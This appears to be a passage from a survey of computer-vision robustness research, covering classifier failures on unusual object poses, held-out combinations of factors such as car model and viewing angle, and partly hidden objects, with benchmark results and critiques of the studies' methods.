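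*Omniview-Tuning* (2024) reports that training also raised the accuracy of three OpenCLIP models by 17 to 22 points on ImageNet-V+, Ruan and colleagues' larger set of 100,000 bad viewpoints. The largest model reached 69.8 percent. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs changed by about two points.

*Eva-VLA* (2025) extended the search to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It searches over all rotations of an object about three axes, and over the position, spread and strength of a point light. It excludes lighting too bright or too dim for the camera to capture a usable image, since any model would fail under it.

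### What a found failure is worth

How much a failure matters in practice depends first on how often the pose occurs. Suppose a classifier mislabels 17 percent of buses in ordinary views and 97 percent in random poses, as Inception-v3 roughly did with Alcorn and colleagues' objects, and one bus in 1,000 is in a random pose. The overall error rate is then 17.08 percent, and recognising every bus in a random pose would barely lower it. Still, an overturned bus may be the one a self-driving car most needs to recognise. A search can justify a closer look at such cases, but estimating the overall error rate requires a sample of natural poses.

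To check that their failures also occur in real photographs, Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 photographs that Inception-v3 had mislabelled and rendered their 3D objects in matching poses. When the photograph looked unlike those in ImageNet, the network also mislabelled 98.3 percent of the renders. For ordinary-looking photographs, it labelled about 45 percent of the renders correctly, so something other than the pose had probably caused many of the errors on those photographs. The strange poses therefore occur in the real world, but this test can't show how common they are because it used only photographs that the network had mislabelled.

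A failure also means less if people cannot recognise the object either. A bus seen from directly below at a great distance may look like a dark rectangle to anyone. Alcorn and colleagues describe many of their failures as recognisable, but they also say that labelling an object in an arbitrary pose is an ill-posed task. Dong and colleagues limited the camera's range to keep objects recognisable. Neither the description nor the limit measures human accuracy, which requires showing people the same images.

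Finally, a failure may disappear after a small change in viewpoint. Madan and colleagues' search stops at the first error, so it shows that a small camera movement can break a correct answer, but not whether another would restore it. An error that disappears this easily probably has a margin just below zero, and in a video the correct label might return in the next frame. ViewFool found failures that persist over a wider range of viewpoints. With the entropy term, the bad viewpoints for ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of about 22 degrees in yaw, and the network still mislabelled 89 percent of the images drawn from them. A robot that approached an object from such a direction would have to move a long way around it before the network labelled it correctly.

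## Training on some combinations of factors and testing on others

A model trained on photographs may fail on a render partly because renders look different from photographs. Researchers can rule this out by using renders for both training and testing, and withholding some combinations of factor values from the training set. For example, a network might learn from images of a Ford Thunderbird seen from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer seen from the side, and then have to recognise a Thunderbird seen from the side. This is a held-out combination because the training images show the car and the angle, but never together.

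This kind of test shows how a type of network learns from a training set that researchers designed. It is less informative about a model already in use, because nobody controlled which combinations of factors appeared in its training photographs.

### Car models and viewpoints

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, built a dataset called Biased-Cars to train networks on some combinations of car model and viewing angle and test them on others. It has 15,000 images of five car models in a virtual city, with varying paint, light, distance, background and clutter. The images show each car from angles between the front and the side. The researchers divided these 90 degrees into five bins, which gives 25 combinations of car model and angle. The grid shows one way to divide the combinations between training and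 testing, with letters for the car models.

| Car model | 0–18° | 18–36° | 36–54° | 54–72° | 72–90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Test | Train | Train | | |
| B | | Test | Train | Train | |
| C | | | Test | Train | Train |
| D | Train | | | Test | Train |
| E | Train | Train | | | Test |

The researchers withheld one cell in every row and column for testing. They drew training sets from the other cells, varying how many cells each set covered but always using equally many per row and column, so that no car or angle was more common than another. In the grid above, training covers 10 of the 25 combinations, and the empty cells are unused. Every training set had 3,400 images, so each combination had 340 images with 10 cells and 170 with 20. A gain from covering more cells therefore can't come from having more images.

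The networks learned to name both the car and the angle, and their score was the geometric mean of the two accuracies (the square root of their product). As training covered more combinations, this score rose substantially on the withheld combinations and fell somewhat on new images of the trained ones. Accuracy on cars alone or angles alone did not always rise steadily, which Madan and colleagues attribute to the random choice of combinations.

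Adding more combinations to the training set also brings the training angles closer to the withheld ones. For a car withheld at 0–18°, a training image at 20° shows almost the same view. To check whether this explained the gain, the researchers added the nearest angles first and then progressively more distant ones, and accuracy on the withheld combinations still rose. The trend also appeared in iLab-2M, a set of photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, so it is not limited to rendered images. With more combinations in training, the networks also got better at estimating the angle of four new car models and at naming the five familiar cars from behind, outside the range of training angles.

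The design of the network mattered too. A shared network uses the same layers for both tasks until it splits near the end, while separate networks share no layers. On the trained combinations, shared networks did as well or slightly better. On the withheld combinations, separate networks did far better with each of the five convolutional designs tested, and networks that split into two branches earlier did better than those that split later. Separate networks also beat a widened shared network with eight times as many units, so size does not explain their advantage. Most ImageNet classifiers only name the object, so the finding matters mainly for systems that must also estimate pose, such as a robot about to grasp a mug.

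Madan and colleagues then examined individual units, the small computing elements whose outputs make up a network's features. They scaled each unit's average response to every cell of the grid to lie between 0 and 1 and calculated

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

invariance = 1 − (highest − lowest response to the preferred car across angles)

specialisation = √(selectivity × invariance)

where a is the unit's average response to the car it responds to most, and b its average response to the others. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, selectivity is 0.6. If the response to the preferred car varies only between 0.7 and 0.9 across angles, invariance is 0.8 and specialisation 0.69. A unit that responds only to the Thunderbird from the front is perfectly selective, but its invariance is 0, so its specialisation is 0 as well. It would be no help with the Thunderbird's side view. The researchers scored units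 that prefer an angle, whatever the car, in the same way.

Specialisation rose as training covered more combinations, and was higher in separate networks than in shared ones. Accuracy on withheld combinations followed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that specialised units allow networks to handle unseen combinations. This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence is only a correlation. More diverse training might raise both specialisation and accuracy without one causing the other, and a separate network that only names cars has little need to keep information about the angle. Switching off the most specialised units and measuring accuracy again would be a more direct test.

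### More images or more combinations

Machine-learning developers often expect larger datasets to solve such problems. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested this on several datasets of simple shapes, coloured digits and the animals from *PUG*. They took two factors with n values each, such as shape and colour, and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch to identify both, using k combinations per value. With n = 3 and k = 2, for instance, each shape appears in two of the three colours.

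In this small setting, the network labelled nearly all images of the trained combinations correctly. On unseen combinations, its accuracy usually fell by 3 to 17 percent on one of the two factors and by much more on the other. For example, its accuracy in naming coloured digits fell by about 78 percent. This pattern suggests that the network uses the easier factor as a shortcut to guess the harder one.

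Uselis and colleagues then quadrupled the number of images, from 7,500 to 30,000 for two datasets and up to 120,000 for two others. Accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60 to 80 percent lower than on trained ones. However, this test used n = 3 and k = 1, so each shape had a single colour. If all cubes are red and everything red is a cube, colour predicts shape perfectly, and adding more red cubes cannot teach a network to tell the two factors apart. The test shows that more images cannot replace missing combinations when training has one combination per value, but they might still help when training covers half the grid. Madan and colleagues offer evidence on this, because they chose the size of their training sets by adding images until accuracy on withheld combinations stopped improving. For Biased-Cars, it levelled off at 3,400 images.

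Adding combinations did help. The table gives the approximate accuracy on unseen combinations that Uselis and colleagues report at different levels of coverage.

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | About chance |
| 25–75% | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | Above 90% on most datasets |

Between 25 and 75 percent, the failure came mainly from the network's final classifier. A new linear classifier, trained on the network's features with examples of every combination, identified both factors almost perfectly. The features therefore contained the necessary information, but the original classifier had learned boundaries that fit the trained combinations and put the unseen ones on the wrong side.

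Above 75 percent, the features also became nearly additive. In the formula of Aubry and Russell, this means that the interaction Δ is close to zero:

F(car, angle) ≈ F₁(car) + F₂(angle)

If the features are exactly additive, a program can work out an unseen combination from three known ones:

F(Thunderbird, side) = F(Thunderbird, front) + F(Lancer, side) − F(Lancer, front)

Uselis and colleagues prove that a network with additive features needs only two combinations per value to handle all the rest, provided the feature vectors of the individual values are sufficiently independent. But the proof assumes additive features, and the networks in the experiment acquired them only after training on most of the grid.

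For a fixed number of training images, accuracy on unseen combinations also rose when the factors had more values and training covered all but one combination per value. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in a Target Domain by Generalizing Basic Visual Factors from a Source Domain* (2022) reports a similar result for networks that learned shape and colour from one set of images and then had to handle new combinations in a set of animal pictures. More shapes and colours in the first set generally led to higher accuracy on the animal pictures.

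Large pretrained models have partly additive features. Uselis and colleagues estimated a feature vector for each factor value from two combinations containing it, then used these vectors to label the other combinations. On PUG: Animals, all four pretrained models named the background correctly in more than 90 percent of cases. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on shapes, animals and sizes, but no model did well on every factor. "Unseen" has a weaker meaning here, because the combinations were held out only from the labelling method on top of the frozen features. CLIP's own training data may well have included an elephant in a museum.

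### Values that never appeared in training

Researchers can also leave a value out of training entirely, for example by excluding all museum scenes instead of only those with elephants. *PUG* did this with PUG: Animals. It trained a ResNet-50 on 50 of the 64 environments and tested it on the other 14, where the model named the animal correctly in 80 percent of the images. Guessing among the 70 animals would give 1.4 percent. Accuracy was much lower when the model was trained on only 30 environments and tested on the other 34.

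Training on fewer environments also meant training on about 40 percent fewer images, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of fewer backgrounds from the effect of fewer images. The 80 percent score also applies only to familiar animals, because training and testing used the same 3D models. For example, the network had to recognise a known elephant in a new place, not a new elephant.

A network trained only on medium-sized animals recognised small and large ones well, but one trained only on small animals did worse on medium and large ones. Medium sizes are closer to both extremes, and a small animal takes up too few pixels to show much detail.

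In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) trained more than 2,000 models, using 17 learning methods, to predict the value of every factor in an image, such as an object's size, colour and position. One split withheld combinations of factor values, another withheld values between those in training (interpolation), and a third withheld all values above a threshold (extrapolation). Each training set contained about 30 percent of the images. All methods did much worse on the withheld images than on a random sample, and the drop was largest on MPI3D, a set of photographs of real objects mounted on a robotic finger.

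When extrapolating, the models tended to answer with a value from the range they already knew. Schott and colleagues measured this with the ratio

r = |predicted value − training average| / |true value − training average|

Suppose a model is trained on objects of sizes 1 to 3, with an average of 2, and then predicts size 3 for an object of size 5. Its prediction is 1 above the average and the true size is 3 above it, so the ratio r is 1/3. Most ratios were between 0 and 1, so the models' predictions for unseen values were too close to the average. Different models made similar errors.

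Yet a new value of one factor hardly affected predictions of the others. A model that misjudged the size of an unusually large heart could usually still predict its position almost as well as in the random split, although results varied much more between models. This helps explain why PUG's ResNet-50 did fairly well, since it had to name only the familiar animal, not the unfamiliar place.

Shapes3D, a set of renders of one object in a coloured room, was an exception. Models did well there on unseen combinations of factors and on values between those seen in training. Schott and colleagues suggest this is because the floor, wall and object are always in about the same place, so a model can get each colour from a fixed part of the image. In MPI3D, a model first has to locate the robotic finger. Good results on Shapes3D may therefore be weak evidence of how models handle scenes where objects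 move around.

### Variation in only some of the classes

*PUG* reports that adding training images of some animals in every environment lowered accuracy on the remaining combinations of animal and environment. The paper gives no reason, but the network may have learned to treat the environment as a clue to the label. Suppose ten of the 70 animals appear in the museum during training, and the elephant is not among them. Every museum picture then shows one of those ten, so when the network later sees the elephant there, the museum points to the wrong animals. If the museum had never appeared in training, the network would not have linked it to any animal.

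The same step helped with textures. Networks did better on animals with unfamiliar textures if at least ten other animals had appeared in training with every texture. The clue was just as misleading, but the networks probably had more to gain from the varied training. A network trained only on natural coats can rely on the coat to recognise an animal, and seeing some animals covered in grass or asphalt may push it towards using shape.

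Ibrahim and colleagues obtained a much larger effect when they varied a factor for only some classes. For pose, they picked 27 of their 54 classes at random and varied the pose of half the objects in those classes, while all other objects kept their canonical pose. They did the same for the other factors and fine-tuned the same eleven models. The table compares the resulting gaps, in percentage points, with the gaps after training without any variation.

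| Factor | No variation in training | Variation in half of the classes |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 50.0 | 60.3 |
| Background | 22.1 | 46.2 |
| Size | 20.2 | 47.9 |
| Position | 6.4 | 45.9 |
| Light colour | 3.2 | 49.7 |
| Average | 20.4 | 50.0 |

The results caption describes the second set of gaps as differences between the classes seen with and without variation, but the text compares them directly with the first set. If the caption is right, the two columns do not measure quite the same thing, and it is harder to tell from them how much the models lose on the unvaried classes.

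Even so, a lack of training views does not easily explain the figures for light colour. Models that had never seen a chair in coloured light during fine-tuning recognised a chair in coloured light almost as well as one in white light. After fine-tuning on coloured light for other classes, they did far worse on coloured images of classes such as the chair. The training set had linked coloured light to the 27 varied classes, just as the museum was linked to ten animals. A model can use that link to halve the number of possible labels, which helps on the training images but hurts on every coloured image of the other classes.

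Looking at the models' mistakes would test this explanation. If the models use coloured light as a shortcut, they should mistake a chair in red light mostly for objects from the 27 varied classes. If coloured light only makes objects harder to recognise, the wrong labels should come about equally from both halves of the classes.

Varying one class during training helped only the classes very similar to it. The researchers measured similarity by comparing the class names' word vectors from a language model. This is a rough guide, since objects with related names can look quite different. For most other classes, similarity made little difference, though the most dissimilar did worst.

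Variation in one factor carried over slightly to other factors. When half of the training objects varied in one factor, the gaps for the other factors changed by 1 to 3 points on average. Position and light colour benefited most from variation in each other. Pose gained least from variation in any other single factor, but most when the researchers varied all five factors together.

### How different the withheld images are

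Models handle a single missing combination of factors better than a whole missing region of combinations. *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) showed this with variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. The images were black-and-white figures that varied in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Dividing each of these five factors into three ranges gives 243 combinations. Networks trained on all but one combination could rebuild the missing one, small ellipses at certain rotations in one corner. Networks failed to rebuild squares on the right side of the image when all of these were withheld, although the training images included squares on the left and other shapes on the right. They also failed when the training images had no shapes on the right.

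Other researchers had suggested that networks handle new combinations better if each of their numbers tracks one factor, a property called disentanglement. Montero and colleagues found that disentanglement made no difference to success, though it changed the errors. Less disentangled networks tended to draw a blob in the right place, while more disentangled ones drew a familiar shape instead of the square. Even a network that received the true factor values and only had to draw the image failed. This shows a weakness in drawing unseen combinations, not necessarily in recognising them. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) note in *Lost in Latent Space* that it was unclear whether the earlier failures arose when the networks encoded the image.

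When images vary in more than two factors, some held-out combinations can differ more from the training images than others. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, measure this with an index c, roughly the smallest number of factor values that a test image shares with its closest training image. They trained more than 5,000 models on six datasets and counted an answer as correct only if it named every relevant factor. The table shows what c means for a test image of a small blue cube.

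| c | What the training images contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Small blue cubes | Almost all models perfect |
| 2 | Small blue objects, small cubes and blue cubes, but no small blue cubes | Usually better than at c = 1 |
| 1 | Small objects, blue objects and cubes, but never two of these properties together | Much lower accuracy |
| 0 | No small objects, no blue objects and no cubes | No model succeeded |

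Differences in c explain some of the disagreement between studies. A network that has learned "small and blue" as a single feature can pass the test at c = 2, because it has seen small blue objects, but not at c = 1. Camposampiero and colleagues list Schott and colleagues' work among the studies that used the easiest kind of held-out combination. In Biased-Cars the network has to name only two factors, so every withheld pairing has c = 1.

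The index does not account for the size of the missing region. In both of Montero and colleagues' tests with missing combinations, the nearest training image shares four of the five values with the test image, yet the networks passed one test and failed the other because the missing regions differed in size. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that size also matters, and they kept it constant by withholding about 60 percent of the pairs of factor values.

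Using a separate network for each factor handles unseen combinations well but needs about 600 percent more parameters than a standard network. They also propose Attribute Invariant Networks, which need only 16 percent more, and they report a 23.4 percent gain in accuracy over standard networks. Most of the six datasets show simple scenes, such as one object against a plain background, so Biased-Cars, with its street furniture and partly hidden cars, would be a harder test.

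## Tests with partly hidden objects

Most of the tests so far show the whole object. In ordinary photographs, something often hides part of it, such as a cereal box that covers all of a mug except the handle. The box is an occluder, an object or mask that hides part of the object to be recognised. Any model should lose some accuracy on such images because they contain less evidence, which makes it hard to work out how much of the loss a better model could avoid.

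### Four ways to hide an object

The simplest way to hide part of an object is to delete part of the image, usually by setting small squares of pixels, called patches, to black. The rest of the photograph is unchanged, but there is no physical object in front of the hidden part to cast a shadow, and the edges of the holes follow a grid.

An occluder pasted onto the photograph, such as a cut-out skateboard, has a realistic outline and texture. But it casts no shadow, its lighting comes from a different photograph, and it may appear to float in mid-air.

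A rendering engine can place the occluder inside the scene so that it also casts a shadow, as Ruiz and colleagues did in their kitchen scenes, but the images still look rendered. Filmed occlusion looks real and has correct shadows, but it seldom comes with a matching picture in which only the occluder is missing, such as the same cat without the suitcase that half hides it.

| Method | Shadow on the object | Depth order | Outline of the occluder | Matching image with nothing hidden |
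|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted patches | None | None | Squares on a grid | Yes |
| Pasted occluder | None | Overlap right, position often impossible | Plausible if cut from a photograph | Yes |
| Rendered occluder | Computed | Right | Plausible | Yes |
| Filmed occlusion | Real | Real | Real | Rarely |

Researchers can get real occlusion and a matching unoccluded image by staging the scene. For *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023), Lee, Bargal and colleagues put more than 40 objects on a wooden table and moved a painted wooden block or piece of cardboard across the camera's view, taking one clear photograph and twelve occluded ones of each object. Like LeCun and colleagues' turntable photographs, this takes studio work, and it covers only one kind of occluder.

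### How much is hidden

The occlusion level is usually the share of the object that is out of view:

occlusion level = hidden area of the object / whole area of the object

Both areas are measured in pixels. Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, sort images into four levels: nothing hidden, 20–40 percent, 40–60 percent and 60–80 percent. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) still uses these levels to test a program that estimates which way an object faces. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, use only three levels (none, up to half, more than half), so an object 5 percent hidden counts the same as one 49 percent hidden.

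Other researchers report the hidden share of the whole image rather than of the object. If a car fills 30 percent of a picture, a solid block over half the picture can hide all of the car or none of it.

The percentage of an object that is hidden is a poor measure of how much identifying detail remains. Hiding the rear half of an elephant leaves its trunk, ears and tusks visible, while hiding the front half leaves a large grey body and a thin tail. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) used the attention of a separate network to estimate which pixels matter, and noted that half of the foreground information may lie in only 10 percent of an image's pixels. The transformer they tested, DeiT-B, correctly labelled 81.7 percent of intact ImageNet photographs, 75.5 percent when a random half of the patches was black, and between 68 and 72 percent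 when half of the foreground or half of the background information was removed.

The choice of labels matters too. Half a car is enough to tell it from a parrot, but perhaps not from last year's model.

### Deleting patches

In their PatchDrop test, Naseer and colleagues divided each photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out some of them. When a random half of the patches were blacked out, ResNet-50 labelled 0.1 percent of the photographs correctly, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. DeiT-S, a transformer with about as many parameters, scored 70 percent. The larger DeiT-B still scored 37 percent with nine tenths of the image blacked out. Naseer and colleagues attribute the transformers' accuracy to attention, the mechanism that compares patches, because the later layers concentrated on the patches that remained.

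The black squares matched the squares that these transformers divide an image into, which could have favoured them. Naseer and colleagues therefore shifted the mask so the two grids no longer lined up. The transformers kept their lead, although one, ViT-L, did markedly worse. Masks of single pixels lowered accuracy further but left the models in the same order, while very large squares narrowed the gap considerably. *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) applied PatchDrop to chat-style vision-language models, which also held up fairly well.

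A score of 0.1 percent seems too low for a network that can still see half of the picture. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found that as they blacked out patches, ResNet-50's answers drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its answers changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant patches first. The network was apparently reacting to the black squares, which look something like a crossword. Retraining it on images with half of the patches missing reduced the problem. With a transformer, researchers can avoid the problem altogether by leaving the missing patches out of the input.

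One of Naseer and colleagues' own tests supports this reading. They shrank each photograph to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224 by 224 image. This hides no part of the object, yet ResNet-50 scored only 5.4 percent, while DeiT-S scored 62.9 percent. PatchDrop therefore measures a network's tolerance of black areas as well as its ability to recognise an object from its parts.

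Lee and colleagues argue that patch dropping is a poor substitute for occlusion because real occluders have their own shape and texture. They also note that earlier comparisons used old convolutional networks. They compared ConvNeXt, a newer one, with Swin, a transformer of similar size and accuracy. One test set contains ImageNet photographs with pasted cut-outs of things that are not ImageNet classes, such as drones and popcorn. The other contains the staged photographs, where an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the network's top five.

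| Network | Ordinary photographs | Pasted occluders | Staged photographs (top five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1% | 47.6% | 40.4% |
| Swin-T | 81.2% | 56.5% | 41.9% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.1% | 49.4% | 48.4% |
| Swin-S | 83.2% | 60.4% | 44.3% |

Transformers reliably handle occlusion better only when the occluders are pasted in, where they lead by 9 to 11 points. Lee and colleagues nevertheless conclude emphatically that transformers handle occlusion better. On the staged photographs, the larger Swin model was behind ConvNeXt, though that set has only about 40 objects, so a few unusual ones could account for the gap. Both Swin models were also behind in Ruiz and colleagues' rendered scenes.

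### Networks built for occlusion

Kortylewski and colleagues designed a network that looks for the occluder. A compositional network starts with the features that a convolutional network computes at each position in an image. It groups similar features into a dictionary of parts, such as a wheel or a window, and stores templates for each class that describe which parts to expect where. In simplified form, the score of a class is

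score(class) = max over templates of Σ max[log P(feature | class, template, position), log P(feature | occluder)]

where the sum runs over all positions. If a bush hides a car's front wheel, the features there fit the occluder better than they fit the car. The network then uses the occluder's probability, which is the same for every class and so favours none of them. A standard classifier has no such step, and the leaves can count as evidence for a wrong label.

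Kortylewski and colleagues tested the design on two sets of vehicle images. In Occluded-Vehicles, white boxes, noise, textures or cut-out objects cover part of the vehicle. Occluded-COCO-Vehicles consists of photographs from COCO, a large photo collection, in which real objects partly hide the vehicle. The longer version of the paper, *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), also covers detection, where the program has to find the vehicle as well as name it. The table gives average precision (100 is the best score) on COCO photographs with real occlusion. Faster R-CNN is a standard detector.

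| Detector | Nothing hidden | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 77.2 | 59.0 | 40.8 | 24.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, with pasted occluders in training | 82.5 | 66.0 | 50.7 | 45.6 |
| Compositional network | 86.8 | 77.8 | 65.4 | 59.6 |

The compositional network was trained only on unoccluded vehicles, but when most of the vehicle was hidden, it scored 14 points higher than the detector trained on occluded ones. A version of the network that gave more weight to the vehicle's surroundings scored only 40.4 at the highest level of occlusion.

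### Real occlusion and human viewers

Kassaw and colleagues note that earlier comparisons of this kind used few classes, few real occluders and older models. Their benchmark, IRUO, has about 88,000 images of 23 classes, cropped from videos in which objects pass behind one another. It also includes unoccluded images with artificial occluders added. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet on the unoccluded images and tested them on objects from other videos. The table gives accuracy for six of the 14 versions they tested. Mixup is a training method that blends pairs of images.

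| Model | Nothing hidden | Real, up to half hidden | Real, more than half hidden | Pasted objects, up to half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin with Mixup | 89.4% | 76.0% | 59.7% | 86.3% |
| DeiT | 86.2% | 72.9% | 57.4% | 84.2% |
| ViT | 80.0% | 65.9% | 47.7% | 37.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.3% | 65.1% | 46.8% | 58.7% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 60.9% | 43.0% | 59.3% |
| CompositionalNet | 66.7% | 50.8% | 32.1% | 56.5% |

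Swin with Mixup was the best model at every level of real occlusion, and CompositionalNet, Kortylewski and colleagues' network, was the worst. Kassaw and colleagues observe that accuracy fell at about the same rate for all models, so a model's accuracy on unoccluded images largely predicted its rank on occluded ones. This is true in percentage points, as each of the six models lost between 29 and 35 points from the first column to the third. But Swin lost a third of its first-column accuracy, while CompositionalNet lost more than half.

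They also asked twenty people to label images from a set of 552, and excluded the two who did worst. The others scored 94.7 percent with nothing hidden, 86.2 percent with up to half hidden and 80.0 percent with more than half hidden. Swin with Mixup scored 94.0, 83.7 and 77.2 percent on the same images. With more than half hidden, the difference is about five of 184 images. They had removed small and blurred images, with limits chosen so that the best models scored about 90 percent on unoccluded ones, and people may do better than models on the kind of images removed. For large, sharp images, the result suggests that most of Swin's loss under occlusion comes from missing information rather than a fault that better training could fix.

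### Why the compositional network came last

On IRUO, CompositionalNet ranked last even when nothing hid the objects, almost nine points behind VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, so its main weakness was ordinary recognition. Its occluder model did not make up for this, since it lost 34.6 points from no occlusion to heavy occlusion, compared with 32.5 for VGG-16.

Kassaw and colleagues suggest that IRUO is much more varied than the vehicle images on which the network had done well. This is plausible because IRUO's classes include tigers, parrots, fish and people, whose parts move. A tiger may be lying down, running or curled up, whereas a car is rigid and its wheels are always at the bottom, so a few templates cover most views. The researchers also left out boats and the general vehicle class because they had too few unoccluded examples, so the benchmark lacks some of the objects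 that suit the network best.

A related compositional network, which takes account of the scene, had similar trouble with partly hidden groceries. According to *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context* (2025), it did significantly worse on them than on the COCO images for which its developers had reported results. The paper suggests that the grocery images are harder.

The compositional network may also have been poorly tuned. Methods often do best when their inventors run them, and a compositional network has more parts to set up than a standard one, although Kassaw and colleagues did search for good training settings for every model. Running their version of the network on Occluded-Vehicles would show whether it can match the original results there.

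### Can artificial occluders replace real ones?

Artificial occluders are easy to make, and the researcher knows exactly what they hide. Kassaw and colleagues tested whether models rank the same under artificial occlusion as under real occlusion, using white boxes, black boxes, noise, a zebra-print texture and cut-out objects. They compared the five resulting rankings and the one from real occlusion with a Friedman test, which checks whether several rankings of the same items agree more than chance would predict. The rankings did at both levels of occlusion, with p-values below 10⁻⁸. They conclude that artificial occlusion is a reasonable substitute for real occlusion when comparing models.

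A tiny p-value shows only that the rankings are not random. Dividing the test statistic by its largest possible value gives a better measure of agreement, where 1 means identical rankings. This measure is 0.91 for light occlusion and 0.84 for heavy occlusion. Both values are high, but five of the six judges are artificial, and the agreement may be mostly among those five. The 14 versions also come from only seven network designs, with large gaps between the best and the worst.

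Artificial occluders can give a misleading ranking. The plain ViT came last with all five of them at both levels, but 8th and 11th of 14 with real ones. Its last place also conflicts with the PatchDrop results, where ViT models did well, so this model's fine-tuning may be the cause.

Losses measured with artificial occluders are a poor guide to losses from real ones. With up to half of the object hidden, Swin with Mixup lost 13.4 points to real occluders and 3.1 to pasted objects, while ResNet-50 lost 14.2 and 20.6 points respectively. Swin's lead over ResNet-50 was 10.9 points in the real scenes, about the same as with nothing hidden, but 27.6 points in the pasted ones. Lee and colleagues' results show the same pattern. Real scenes may also differ from pasted ones in other ways, such as crowding, so some of Swin's loss in real scenes may not be due to occlusion.

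### Fences, leaves and snow

A fence hides an object in many thin strips. Kassaw and colleagues call this diffuse occlusion and measure it by the average share of an occluding pixel's neighbours that are not occluding. The share is near zero for a large box and high for a wire mesh.

One study compared Swin with people on images covered by grey boxes or by grids of thin lines. At high levels of occlusion, people and Swin did about equally well with boxes, but people did much better with grids. At the highest level, the gap was about 9 points larger for grids than for boxes. In another test with small squares, Swin fell behind people when the squares were 4 pixels wide or less, but hardly at all when they were 16 pixels wide. Only five people took part in each test, labelling 50 images each. That gives about 20 answers for each combination of the three occluder types and four levels, so the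 9-point figure could easily be off by several points.

The proposed explanation is that Swin first summarises the image in patches of 4 by 4 pixels. A large occluder covers some patches and leaves others fully visible, and attention can ignore the covered ones. Fine occluders cover part of nearly every patch. If a mask hides each pixel with probability 1/2, a given patch has a 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶) chance of staying fully visible.

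Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, found a similar effect in CLIP models without a human comparison. They collected about 50 photographs of each of 18 vehicles, such as the T-72 and Leopard 2 tanks, and covered between 0 and 100 percent of each image with grey in steps of 5 percent. The grey took the form of snow (dots 1 to 3 pixels wide), rain, vertical bars, random cells of a grid, or a curtain moving in from the left. They summarise each model's results as

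NAUC = average accuracy over all levels / accuracy with nothing hidden

NAUC stands for normalised area under the curve. Joining neighbouring accuracies with straight lines and measuring the area underneath gives the average. A score of 100 percent would mean no loss at any occlusion level, which is impossible because a model can only guess among the 18 vehicles when the image is fully grey.

For PE-Core-ViT-L, a CLIP-type model that recognised 81.0 percent of the clear images, NAUC was 60.4 percent for snow and 62.2 percent for rain, compared with 78.8 percent for the curtain, 81.1 percent for bars and 76.7 percent for grid cells. With about 80 percent of the image covered, bars lowered the model's accuracy by 21.6 points and rain lowered it by 60.2. The grid cells are scattered like snowflakes but are much larger, and the model's NAUC was higher with them, which suggests that the size of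 the pieces matters more than how widely they are spread.

Transformers did better here as well. The original CLIP models with a ResNet and with a ViT-B/16 both recognised 34.8 percent of the clear images, but for snow the ResNet model had an NAUC of 38.2 percent and the ViT-B/16 model 60.0 percent. For the curtain, their scores were nearly the same, at 72.2 and 74.8 percent. Larger models also did better, with an average NAUC of 56.0 percent for the smallest PE-Core model and 76.6 percent for the largest. But the largest model also takes images twice as wide, so the gain may not come from its size alone.

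Van Woerden and colleagues report that further training makes CLIP less robust. The table shows their results for snow with one model, CLIPA-ViT-L/14. The last column is the product of the two before it and gives the average accuracy over all levels of snow.

| Training | Accuracy with nothing hidden | NAUC for snow | Average accuracy in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30.0% |
| Linear evaluation | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30.2% |
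| Fine-tuning | 93.3% | 44.5% | 41.5% |

NAUC fell after both fine-tuning and linear evaluation, partly because, as van Woerden and colleagues acknowledge, it is divided by the starting accuracy, which was higher after training. Fine-tuning improved recognition, and the fine-tuned model was at least as accurate as the model without further training at every level of snow. Linear evaluation, however, made the model more fragile. With 30 percent of the image under snow, it recognised 43.1 percent of the vehicles, compared with 49.1 percent without further training. Both the accuracies and the ratio matter when choosing a model for use in snow.

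### What the occluder looks like

Grey masks remove information but add little that could mislead a model. *OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2026) measures the effect of the occluder's appearance by covering photographs from Stanford Cars, a set of 196 car models, with irregular masks filled with plain grey, smoke, vegetation or rubble. A classifier trained on clear images did worst with vegetation and rubble, although the grey masks hid just as much. Attention maps show the model's attention shifting from the car to the leaves or stones.

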